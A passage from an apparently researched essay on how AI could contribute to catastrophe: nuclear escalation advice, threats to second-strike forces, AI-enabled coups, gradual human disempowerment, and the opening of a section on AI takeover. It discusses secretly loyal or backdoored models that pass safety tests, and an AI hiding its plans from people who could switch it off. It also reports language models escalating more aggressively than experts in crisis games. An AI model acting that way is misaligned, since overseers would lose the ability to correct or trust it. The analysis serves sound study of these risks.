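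No humans played the game, so it doesn't show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. Payne cites a 2024 experiment in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and how the researchers framed the scenario strongly affected the models' behavior. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and all three models are now out of date. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests frontier models on escalation, proliferation and arms control.

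GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change. But an official who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines could have concluded that it was a cautious adviser, then relied on it in the sort of urgent crisis where it was not cautious.

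Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The more realistic danger is that tired officials with little time follow a model's advice. A game played entirely between models doesn't measure how likely officials are to do that.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Nikita Lalwani explained in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that a first strike would be suicidal as long as both sides have this capability. States protect it largely by hiding nuclear missiles in submarines or on mobile launchers.

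An attacker who wanted to disarm a rival would have to find all of its mobile launchers and missile submarines and destroy them at nearly the same time, along with the missiles in fixed silos. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* adds that an attacker with a working missile defence might not need to destroy every missile, because the defence could stop some of those that survived. AI could help with the search by picking out a launcher in millions of satellite images, or a submarine's faint noise in recordings from the sea. An AI could do this with narrow technical skill, without being able to plan a campaign or hold a conversation.

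A launcher that has been found can still escape by moving while the missile is on its way. If it can drive in any direction at 60 kilometres an hour, after ten minutes it could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. With a weapon that arrives in two minutes, the area shrinks to about 13 square kilometres. Geist and Lohn report a RAND analysis in which an attacker needed three large thermonuclear warheads with a ten-minute flight time to be confident of destroying one launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by could do the same. The attacker therefore needs weapons near its target as well as capable software, and the rival might notice it moving them into place.

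A real disarming strike also has to work almost perfectly. Suppose a state attacks 50 launchers and has an independent 98% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying them all is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance that at least one survives and can destroy a city.

Recent work is mostly sceptical that AI could make a successful first strike possible, though less so than it would have been in 2018. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a large technological lead might allow one, but not with enough certainty to justify the risk. By contrast, *AI and ISR*, a forum post, cites researchers who think a moderately sized fleet of radar satellites could almost continuously watch most of the places where mobile missiles might be.

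How capable the AI would have to be also depends on the defender. Strategists widely regard missile submarines as secure, as *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* notes, but CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that China's are probably vulnerable already because they are far noisier than American and Russian ones. They also can't strike most of the United States from the protected waters where they would have to stay in a crisis. China therefore relies mainly on its mobile missiles, so an American advance in tracking launchers would threaten China much more than it would threaten a country with quiet submarines.

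A state may become frightened long before an attack on it could succeed. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". An attacker needs to be nearly certain that it can destroy all of the defender's missiles, but the defender has reason to worry once it doubts that enough of them would survive. It might then build more weapons, or plan to fire as soon as it thinks an attack has begun. Geist and Lohn saw this in Russia's renewed investment in large silo-based missiles, which Russia might have to launch during an attack because they would probably not survive it.

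Several AI researchers at the workshops expected that states could fool an AI tracking their launchers. A state confident that it could do this would have less reason to fire early. Geist and Lohn also suggest agreements to keep the weapons needed for a strike away from a rival's launchers, which would be easier to verify than a ban on software.

### Weapons research and decisive superiority

The first three mechanisms could work with AI no better than today's, but the fourth needs more capable AI. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build superintelligence could easily overcome everyone else's defences.

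In this argument, AI takes over AI research, and one state's small lead grows until its rivals can't catch up. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences, such as cyberweapons that disable a rival's nuclear forces, drone swarms, or a missile shield. Automated factories produce them in enormous numbers. The leader can then disarm its rivals by force, or make them surrender by threatening to.

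Missile defence would make the biggest difference in the example of the 50 launchers. If each surviving launcher had one missile, and the attacker had an independent 90% chance of shooting down each missile, the chance of at least one getting through would fall from about 64% to under 10%. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, expects AI-assisted research to make better detection, guidance and missile defence practical together. But most governments would probably still consider a 10% chance of losing a city far too high.

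This mechanism needs at least Level 3, because the AI must carry out long research projects in AI and weapons engineering as well as professional teams do. It may need Level 4, since someone has to build and test the results. Luuk's point about physical experiments applies here, because faster thinking doesn't shorten a missile test or the construction of a shipyard. Human workers could do the building, but rivals would then have years to respond with their own weapons or with the preventive attack that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict.

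The opposing view, which Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine", is that AI will do much of the work people do now, faster and more cheaply, without letting one country prevail over all the others. Patell and Guest also note that a decisive advantage requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Such an advantage therefore looks possible at Level 3 but much more plausible at Levels 4 and 5. If AI stalled at Level 2, human scientists could still invent such weapons with its help, but no country would have the runaway lead that makes the argument frightening.

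If every government were sure that AI could never produce decisive superiority, few would have a reason to launch a preventive attack on a rival's data centres. Since nobody can be sure, a state could start a war to stop a rival from gaining an advantage that AI could never have provided.

### Risk that falls as capability rises

The definition of a minimum capability level works well for weapons research, where better AI makes catastrophe more likely. For the other mechanisms, the chance of catastrophe, P(*c*), may hardly depend on the AI's capability *c*, or may rise and then fall as *c* increases.

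If the risk rises and then falls as AI improves, a plateau isn't automatically safer than further progress. In the false-alarm example, AI that stalled at one false alarm in 20 would leave leaders at the most dangerous point, and better AI would move them past it. Leaders could also get past that point without better AI, by learning how often the system is wrong or by keeping it out of such decisions. Geist and Lohn expect the danger to fall as people come to understand a system's limitations, and that understanding could grow during a plateau.

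Geist and Lohn suggest that a missile-tracking system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works, because it adds to uncertainty. But a state that could find all its rival's missiles could threaten or attack that rival with much less to fear, so perfecting the system might replace one danger with another.

The table places each mechanism on the ladder as far as it fits.

| Mechanism | What it mainly depends on | Lowest level |
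|---|---|---|
| Preventive attack | Beliefs about a rival's future AI | None; possible even below Level 1 |
| Faulty advice | Trust, and too little time to check | Level 1, or simpler software that leaders trust |
| Threat to submarines and mobile missiles | Sensors, nearby weapons and narrow technical skill | No fixed level; fear may come long before the real ability |
| Weapons research | Automated research, factories and time | Level 3, and probably Level 4 to build weapons quickly |

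Each of the first three would lead to a catastrophe only if a war followed and grew very large, and none would permanently end human control by itself. Weapons research could do that without a war, if the other states surrendered and a handful of people commanded the winner's AI.

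## Seizure of power by a small group using AI

A small group can take over a country without AI and without defeating a foreign state. Soldiers and politicians have overthrown governments throughout history, and twentieth-century dictators killed tens of millions of people. Strictly speaking, the minimum AI capability for this route is therefore zero, so no plateau could close it.

AI could still change this route a great deal, because every ruler so far has depended on people who could refuse to obey. The useful question is how capable AI must be before a ruler no longer needs them.

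### The people a ruler needs

In 1973 President Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. A third official dismissed him, but the departures caused an outcry that badly damaged Nixon. More recently, Melanie Krause resigned as acting head of the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), over an arrangement to share tax data with immigration authorities, according to *Treasury inspector general warns about IRS sharing data with ICE*.

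The fewer people an order has to pass through, the less likely anyone is to expose it. Suppose an illegal order needs 200 officials, and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If AI does the work of 190 of them, the chance rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A ruler could therefore gain a lot from AI that replaces most officials, even if it can't replace them all.

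The table gives rough judgements of how capable AI would have to be to replace each group.

| People a ruler needs | How they can refuse | AI that could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Leak, delay or resign | Level 2 for routine cases, Level 3 for most posts |
| AI researchers | Expose a model that someone has tampered with | Level 3 in their field |
| Soldiers and police | Refuse to shoot or make arrests | Level 4 |
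| Other workers | Strike | Level 3 for office work, Level 4 for the rest |

### Three ways around refusal

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways a leader could use AI to get around these people: AI that openly obeys one person, AI that is secretly loyal to one person, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI. They focus on AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, together with robots that can fully replace soldiers, a combination of Levels 4 and 5. In April 2025, they thought AI would have to become far more capable to notably raise the risk of coups.

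AI can be made openly loyal to a leader before anyone plans a coup. In one scenario, an army facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robot soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so the robots may carry out an illegal order from him. In a civilian scenario, a popular president replaces officials with AI that puts presidential instructions first and makes only minimal legal checks. The robot soldiers require Level 4, while the civilian AI requires about Level 3 to run whole departments.

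Secret loyalty is harder to arrange. The head of an AI company might first replace its researchers with obedient AI, then order this workforce to build a model that appears to serve its users but works for him. Each model would build the same loyalty into its successor. Eventually an army would buy systems based on these models, and the systems would pass the army's safety tests and later seize power for him.

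Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to make the AI of 2025 secretly loyal to someone. It would take a lot of technical work that other people might notice, and the deception that researchers could train into a model was basic and easy to discover. People might be able to plant a trojan, which makes a model misbehave in response to a few rare inputs, but a secretly loyal model would have to pursue someone's interests flexibly in situations nobody had foreseen. That probably takes at least Level 3, and Level 4 if the systems are to use force themselves.

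Exclusive access would give a few people AI that nobody else could match, even if no army or ministry had installed it. They could use it to design weapons, hack into an army's robots, or find legal weaknesses in the constitution. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in four months. A company four months ahead of its rivals could then have as big a lead as ChatGPT had over GPT-2, a model about three years older. Seizing power this way requires Level 5 in at least some fields, because the group's AI has to outdo everyone else's experts.

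A plateau would weaken exclusive access the most, since rivals could catch up once the leader stopped improving. It would also help auditors search for secret loyalties, because they could use AI as capable as the AI they were checking. It would have much less effect on open loyalty, which depends on whom the AI obeys rather than how far ahead it is.

### Plans made by people

As with misuse, people can do the planning in a coup, so the AI doesn't have to be a strategist. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI concerns systems that combine advanced skills, the ability to make and carry out plans, and an accurate understanding of what power would let them do. Plotters can supply that understanding themselves. They can also divide the plan into tasks, give the tasks to AI that is excellent at hacking or propaganda, and decide what to do when something goes wrong.

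Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a precedent for this division of labour. It was a sophisticated weapon but had no goals or strategy. People spent years planning the operation and gathering intelligence for it.

If humans do the planning, the AI therefore only has to carry out parts of a seizure of power rather than devise one, which lowers the minimum capability, perhaps from Level 5 to Level 2 or 3. But a person can direct only so many AI systems at once. To use thousands, a plotter needs either human lieutenants, who might refuse or reveal the plot, or AI that can manage other AI through a long project, which requires Level 3. The plotters' constant instructions to their AI would also leave records that investigators might find.

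### Holding power with AI officials

A ruler who already holds office may need less capable AI to stay there than a group would need to take power by force. Barak (2026) notes in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that authoritarian regimes have needed large, obedient bureaucracies to spy on their citizens. In East Germany, one percent of the population served as informants alongside the full-time secret police. AI officials could do this work without leaking or disobeying illegal orders. Barak adds in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that they also wouldn't resign. Governments already control the police and the army, so he thinks this would take neither robots nor the intelligence of a Nobel laureate.

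Barak gives the example of an IRS with an AI workforce, whose leaders could open tax investigations into their political enemies on a large scale. Even AIs that would refuse to knowingly help a tyrant could carry out these investigations, because each might be following the rules with no way of knowing that someone had chosen its target for political reasons. A human auditor goes home, reads the news and may work out what is happening.

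In Barak's untested judgement, current models are arguably at or near the level needed to automate much of the IRS's work. Some of the necessary parts are already being put in place. Klippenstein reports in *You Do Not Hate The IRS Enough* that the agency plans to use AI to replace nearly 30,000 employees it lost to cuts. Crump describes in *The government’s massive data dragnet isn’t about efficiency — it’s about fear* a March 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to share data with one another and get access to data from state programmes they fund. Barak also cites research showing that language models can identify the people behind anonymous data on a large scale.

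These changes would make it easier for a leader to persecute opponents, though they don't show that anyone intends to. Governments also have ordinary reasons to want cheaper administration. Level 2 looks sufficient for mass surveillance and selective prosecution if the ruler has the data and the police still obey. Running most of a government without human officials would take Level 3.

### Making power permanent

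Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could make it possible to keep a regime's goals in force for millions of years. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, which is Level 4. Superintelligence isn't important to their argument, and they allow that AI well below human ability in some areas might be enough.

Regimes have fallen or changed in the past because of foreign intervention, the death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. If AI did all the essential work, a regime would have no human soldiers or workers whose defection could bring it down. AI could also go on applying a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death. Longer life alone might make little difference, though. An analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody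 aged.

Computers can preserve a regime's instructions almost perfectly by keeping several copies and going with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of error, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. This protects against random damage, but not against a flaw that all the copies share. An AI's goals might also drift as it learns about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues propose often resetting AI systems to earlier versions and having those versions check the more experienced ones. They are less certain about this than about storing the instructions.

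In the most extreme version, a separate AI would watch each person all the time. By one estimate, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. That comes to $87,600 per person per year, about seven times the world's annual output per head. If the price fell a hundredfold, which is within the range the same source gives for past decades, the annual cost per person would be $876. According to that source, much less surveillance would probably be enough.

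A permanent regime would also have to dominate the rest of the world. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war, and a dictator who had excellent AI but controlled only one country could be defeated too. The ruler would need AI that reliably shared the regime's goals, or the AI might end up in charge. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such a regime is feasible, but not that it is likely.

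Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, thinks it's implausible that a totalitarian regime would spread across the world and become impossible to overthrow, partly because totalitarian states are rare. He thinks a shift to somewhat more authoritarian government is likelier, but that it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe or last very long. These are initial judgements, and he makes an exception for AI persuasion, which he finds hard to analyse.

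If AI stalled at Level 2 or 3, a dictator would still grow old and depend on human soldiers. Such a plateau would probably keep this route from leading to a permanent loss of human control, but it would not stop a dictator from killing ten million people.

### Soldiers, rivals and oversight

The best reason to doubt that AI short of Level 4 would make much difference is that humans would still be the ones using physical force. East Germany had many informants but still collapsed in 1989, after its security forces let mass protests go ahead. Barak's point that the government already controls the police and army doesn't fully answer this, because formal control doesn't help much if soldiers won't fire on a crowd.

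But a ruler with good surveillance might seldom have to give that order. Police officers who would refuse to shoot protesters may be willing to arrest organisers one at a time on what look like ordinary tax charges, and if enough organisers are in prison, the crowd may never gather. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, when they could keep other forces from intervening. AI at Levels 2 and 3 can therefore reduce the number of people who must cooperate, but not to zero.

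The rivals of a group seeking power will have AI too. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the number of organisations training some of the most expensive models rose from four between 2000 and 2020 to more than twenty afterwards, and that rivals may copy or steal a leader's advances. They still expect fewer organisations to remain at the frontier, because costs are rising, whoever automates research first will progress faster, and governments may merge projects for security. A plateau would remove the advantage of automating research first. Even then, a government could run far more copies of a model than its opponents. It would also have tax records, police and the power to prosecute, which an opposition party couldn't get by subscribing to the same model.

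The companies that supply AI can also refuse. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Anthropic Deadlock Demands Thorough Checks on AI Use* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted the military not use its models for mass surveillance, while the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses". The administration then looked for other suppliers. One company's refusal is a weak check if a competitor will take the work, but Barak, who works at OpenAI, says OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon also rules out domestic mass surveillance. He adds that the real test will be the technical safeguards and monitoring, not the wording of the contract.

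Courts, legislatures and journalists could also use AI to watch the government. Barak points out that an AI inspector could be allowed to read far more secret material than any human, because its operators can erase its memory afterwards. Officials also couldn't hide wrongdoing from it in a large volume of documents. Mass surveillance takes an enormous number of operations, so safeguards don't have to catch every one to prevent it.

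Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to alert several independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. Barak disagrees. He does not want an "AI Snowden" that decides for itself to leak classified information, and he doubts that an AI would know enough about the wider situation to recognise a power grab. Davidson and colleagues share this doubt, since people can feed an AI false information about recent events, so they also recommend that humans review logs of how people use the AI.

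Oversight using AI works only if the overseers have the AI and the legal right to see what the government is doing. Barak says courts and legislatures have been much slower than the executive to adopt AI, and a ruler who wanted to escape scrutiny could try to keep them behind. A plateau would give courts and legislatures time to catch up, but a leader who already had obedient AI officials could use the same time to weaken them.

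## Gradual loss of human influence

People could lose influence over their institutions without anyone intending it, unlike when a ruler deliberately replaces officials and soldiers with AI. This could happen if thousands of companies, ministries and households each switched to AI because it was cheaper or better. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could end in a permanent loss of human control, even without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or an AI that schemes against its makers.

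### Why institutions serve people

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without human work, taxes, soldiers and consent.
3. AI replaces the human work and thinking on which institutions depend.
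4. Institutions that depend less on people drift away from what people want, especially where they already reward something harmful and AI is better at earning the reward.
5. The drifts in the economy, the culture and the state reinforce one another.
6. People end up unable to influence what happens to them, and can't regain that influence.

Institutions have depended on people in every society so far, so the extent of that dependence is easy to overlook. A government that lives on income tax needs citizens who are healthy and educated enough to earn an income. A factory owner has to offer wages that somebody will accept. Both have a practical reason to provide for people, even if they are not kind. States that live on oil money partly show the alternative, since they can care less about what taxpayers think, though they still need soldiers and police.

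Suppose a country's biggest employers replace most of their office staff with AI. Income tax receipts fall, taxes on AI companies make up the difference, and ministers start listening more to those companies. People get more of their news and companionship from AI systems, which spread because they hold attention, and people come to find the change natural. Parliament then permits the next round of replacement. A ministry that might once have restrained the companies now depends on them for its budget.

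Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them, which seems to contradict the claim that institutions neglect people they don't need. Pensioners can vote, and they have working relatives who care about them, so perhaps everyone could keep their influence through elections after their labour had lost its value. Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to become less effective too, because a government that needed neither its citizens' work nor their taxes would have less to lose by ignoring them. That is plausible, but no democracy has been in this position, so there is little evidence either way.

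Only the step in which AI replaces human work requires a certain level of AI capability. The other steps are claims about institutions, and their truth doesn't depend on what AI can do.

### What AI has to be able to replace

Whether AI meets that requirement depends on how many kinds of work it can do and how cheaply. The AI doesn't have to plan anything. An insurer can replace its claims department with software that handles claims, without the software or the managers having a strategy to disempower anyone.

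*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) distinguishes the tasks AI could do in principle from those firms hand over to it, which depend on cost, profit and the difficulty of switching. A firm has no reason to replace a clerk who earns $40,000 a year with an AI that does the same job for $60,000, but it would have one if the AI's price halved, even if the AI became no more capable. Firms could therefore keep replacing workers for years after AI's abilities stopped improving.

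A formula that economists use for two kinds of labour shows why the range of tasks matters so much. Let *A* be the amount of AI labour and *H* the amount of human labour, and let output be

(*A*^*p* + *H*^*p*)^(1/*p*).

The number *p* describes how well AI can stand in for people. At *p* = 1, a unit of AI labour is as good as a unit of human labour for everything. When *p* is below 0, neither can produce anything without the other, so the scarcer one holds output back. If each kind of labour earns what it adds to output, people's share of total income is

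1/(1 + (*A*/*H*)^*p*).

With 100 units of AI labour for each unit of human labour, (*A*/*H*)^*p* is 10 if *p* = 0.5, and people receive 1/11 of the income, or about 9%. If *p* = −1, (*A*/*H*)^*p* is 0.01, and people receive about 99%.

| AI labour per unit of human labour | People's share if *p* = 1 | If *p* = 0.5 | If *p* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 99.99% |

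Abundant AI displaces people only if it can do the tasks that people still do. A building firm with a hundred AI architects and no robot bricklayers can build only as fast as its human bricklayers work. More architects would only make the bricklayers more valuable. Once robots can lay bricks too, more AI means more houses, and the bricklayers' share of the income collapses.

An AI could be brilliant at some tasks without much reducing human influence. One that proved theorems better than any mathematician but couldn't run a warehouse would leave most workers in their jobs, while a mediocre AI that could do every task in an office might replace the whole staff. On the five-level ladder, Level 4 alone would therefore displace far more people than Level 5 alone.

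Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment, and the formula can also illustrate the relative kind. At *p* = 0.5, going from 1 unit of AI labour to 100 raises output from 4 to 121 and people's income from 2 to 11. People are disempowered in the relative sense because their share of output falls from half to one eleventh, even though they are more than five times as rich. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs. The formula can't produce that outcome, because it keeps the human workforce fully employed and doesn't include competition between AI and people for land, energy or food.

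It also leaves out who owns the AI. The 91% that goes to AI labour at *p* = 0.5 ends up with the owners, who are people, at least to begin with. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that productive power may become concentrated in a few companies. Most people could then lose their influence while a small number gained a great deal. For humanity as a whole to lose influence, the owners would have to hand their decisions over to AI, perhaps because owners who made their own decisions kept losing to those who let AI decide.

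### Steady progress, sudden effects

Real economies don't have a single *p*. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI starts to compete with some workers once it passes a minimum level of productivity. Those workers lose out, while people whose work AI assists, such as doctors, teachers and managers, gain. But doctors gain only while AI can't do the rest of their job. If AI stalled before it could, their advantage would last.

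A plateau would mostly freeze *p*, though firms could still raise it by redesigning jobs around what AI does well. The amount of AI labour would keep growing as chips and electricity got cheaper. This growth would continue to reduce people's share in industries where *p* was above 0 when progress stopped, but would make people more valuable in industries where it was below 0.

The effects might also arrive less gradually than the route's name suggests. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models how firms combine people and machines, finds that firms that mix the two can reduce their human share smoothly as AI improves. But if an industry consists of all-human firms and all-machine firms, a small improvement that makes AI production cheaper than human production can wipe out the human firms at once. The industry's employment figures from the year before would have shown little sign of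 trouble.

### When the loss becomes permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as existential only if it is permanent and people have no realistic way to restore their influence. Handing work to AI doesn't by itself meet that standard, because people may still have the right to overrule the AI, someone or something to replace it with, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

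Partial loss of influence looks possible at Level 2 or 3. Level 2 AI can already take over some specialised digital work and advise on the rest. Level 3 AI could run most of an insurer, a newspaper or a tax office. Citizens might find that nobody in the tax office understood how the AI reached its decisions, and that no minister would risk changing a system that worked. That would be a serious loss, but people would still drive the lorries, repair the power lines and staff the army, and the AI would stop if enough of them refused to work.

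Reversing course at Level 3 could still be very hard. The people who used to do the work would have retired or forgotten how, and a country that went back to human staff would have higher costs than its rivals. The political response may also come late. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* argues that by the time displacement shows up in tax receipts or public anger, institutions may already be badly damaged. Recovery would therefore probably take decades, but it may still be possible, since a country that wanted human officials badly enough could train a new generation of them.

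Irreversible loss of influence probably requires Level 4, as a permanent dictatorship does, because until then people can still strike or mutiny. Level 4 would not be enough on its own, because people could live very well without working if they still had the legal right to direct the machines and the machines obeyed them. A plateau at Level 3 would probably rule out a permanent loss, but people might spend most of the plateau with much less say than they have now.

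### Damage without a decisive event

Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that work better and better for purposes other than people's. Institutions might instead break down. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual "decisive" picture, in which a very advanced AI causes one enormous event, with an accumulative one. In the latter, many smaller disruptions weaken a society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't reverse. She compares this to greenhouse gases, which build up to a serious total through emissions that each seem minor.

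The accumulating harms are familiar, such as misinformation, loss of privacy, unfair automated decisions and economic instability. A final shock still occurs, though it might have nothing to do with AI. No single AI action is big enough to explain the outcome.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) breaks a similar argument into three claims: AI causes several kinds of harm, the harms make one another much worse, and the total is catastrophic. Suppose five harms each do 2 units of damage on their own, and every pair of them adds 1 more. The harms contribute 10 units and the pairs another 10, for a total of 20. With ten harms there are 45 pairs and the total is 65, so doubling the number of harms more than triples the damage. The numbers are invented, but a surveillance system that is unpleasant in a stable democracy could plausibly be much worse in a country where disinformation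 has discredited the courts and half the office workers have lost their jobs.

Bales assumes a world in which no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has insatiable goals. His model does not require superhuman planning. He also explains how unremarkable AI could cause more accidents than the people it replaces. It might make more mistakes but be so much cheaper that firms use it anyway, or make fewer mistakes but run systems so interconnected that each failure does more damage.

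Neither argument shows that today's AI is capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. Bales assumes that AI will keep improving until it equals or exceeds people at many tasks, and he aims only to show that the catastrophe is plausible enough to study. Kasirzadeh doesn't try to locate the critical thresholds. Societies have also recovered from world wars and pandemics, so anyone who thinks Level 2 AI could cause an unrecoverable collapse has to explain why societies wouldn't recover this time.

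Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios in Kasirzadeh and in Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. People in them slide towards disaster without organising, striking or voting for someone who promises to stop it, unlike people in earlier technological upheavals. This is a good objection to the claim that the slide is likely, but a weaker one to the claim that it is possible, because people need something to withhold in order to resist, and they lose it during the slide. Resistance would be strongest at Levels 2 and 3, while institutions still needed people. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself provoke severe conflict, so resistance might bring its own dangers.

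### Slow adoption and human control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that people will let themselves lose control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe AI as a transformative tool, like electricity and the internet, that people can and should keep under control. They separate four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen: inventing a method, turning it into a product, getting people to use it, and changing organisations and laws to suit it.

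Their objection does not depend on a plateau. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. AI does good or harm only when people use it, which gives them many opportunities to intervene. The follow-up cites a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI. Many used it for chores such as transcribing notes, but only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice law and professional codes give doctors good reasons not to let a chatbot decide.

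Adoption has grown quickly since then, but estimates of its extent vary with which businesses are counted. The share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to US Census Bureau figures charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives a recent average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 staff. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports higher numbers from narrower groups. Among US businesses whose transactions are tracked by the payments company Ramp, 55.9% paid for AI in September, and nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisation used it regularly.

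The effect on jobs has been tiny by comparison. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that, among firms surveyed by the Census Bureau between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, about nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity over three years, and executives who used AI themselves did so for very little of the week.

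The executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years. If that rate continued, halving employment would take almost 300 years. It may well not continue, since AI has improved a lot since early 2026 and *Organizing Intelligence* gives a reason to expect sudden drops. Employment is also an imperfect measure of influence, because a manager who approves whatever the AI recommends still counts as employed. But institutions still need human workers, so the drift that Kulveit and colleagues fear is far from complete.

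Slow adoption is a better reason to doubt sudden upheaval than to doubt gradual change. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a transformation can be slow and still be unlike any earlier one. If AI reached Level 3 and then stalled, firms would still have decades to work out how to use it, so slow adoption would only delay the loss of human influence.

People can each control their own AI systems and still have no control over where competition takes their industry. Managers might be able to switch off every AI system in their company and still have no practical choice about using them. If one insurer keeps its human claims staff and charges a third more than its rivals, its customers will leave. Laws that bind all the competitors can solve this, as malpractice law does for hospitals. Such laws work less well between countries, and they depend on governments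 still being willing to regulate the companies that fund them.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do. That is close to asking whether *p* will end up above 0 across the whole economy. A plateau that left important work to people would settle the dispute largely in Narayanan and Kapoor's favour. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) makes an exception to his own view for a break in the pattern, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. Such a plateau would also remove that exception.

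Even so, on the "normal technology" view, institutions are unlikely to cope as they are. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls for serious reform of the ways societies organise knowledge, work and government. A plateau would give governments more time for reform, but every year of delay would also leave them with more AI systems they could not easily do without.

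## Takeover by AI systems, and extinction

In a takeover, AI systems seize control on purpose, whereas people can lose control of their institutions gradually without any AI having plans of its own. A takeover therefore requires more of the AI than the other routes do. A terrorist already wants to kill, and a plotter already has a strategy and some followers, but an AI attempting a takeover needs its own reason to seek power. It must also follow a long plan, hide that plan from the people who could switch it off, and gain enough force or influence to win.

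Writers disagree about how capable such an AI would have to be. Some think it would have to outthink humanity. Others think a human-level AI could take over if it had hundreds of millions of copies, or that an even less capable AI could if people had already put it in charge of important things.

### What would make an AI try

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, describes the conditions that an AI's planning ability, goals and incentives would have to meet for it to rationally attempt a takeover.

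To take over, an AI has to be able to find plans, compare them and carry them out. It also has to choose its actions by planning. A language model might be able to plan and still not choose its words by predicting their consequences. Once the AI has a plan, it has to stick to it. Takeover also has to be among the plans it considers, which requires it to know enough about the world and its own position to see how it could gain power.

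For an AI to have a reason to take over, its goals have to concern what happens in the world, over a period long enough for power to be useful. An AI that only had to fetch a coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that needed a month to complete.

Developers are trying to build most of this. A company that wants AI to run a year-long project needs it to make plans, keep to them and aim at results. Any Level 3 AI would come close to meeting the planning requirements, and the Level 2 agents of 2026 meet some of them for a day or so at a time. Carlsmith finds the argument for very long-term goals weaker, because training an AI to make money over the next year may give it goals for that year but is no reason to expect goals that cover the rest of history.

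The incentives depend on five things: how good the AI's best peaceful option is, how much it would value the world after a successful takeover, how much it objects to the methods, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. Let *B* be the value to the AI of its best peaceful option, *S* the value of success after subtracting its objections to the methods, and *F* the value of failure. If the AI weighs outcomes by their probabilities, as Carlsmith roughly assumes, an attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is greater than

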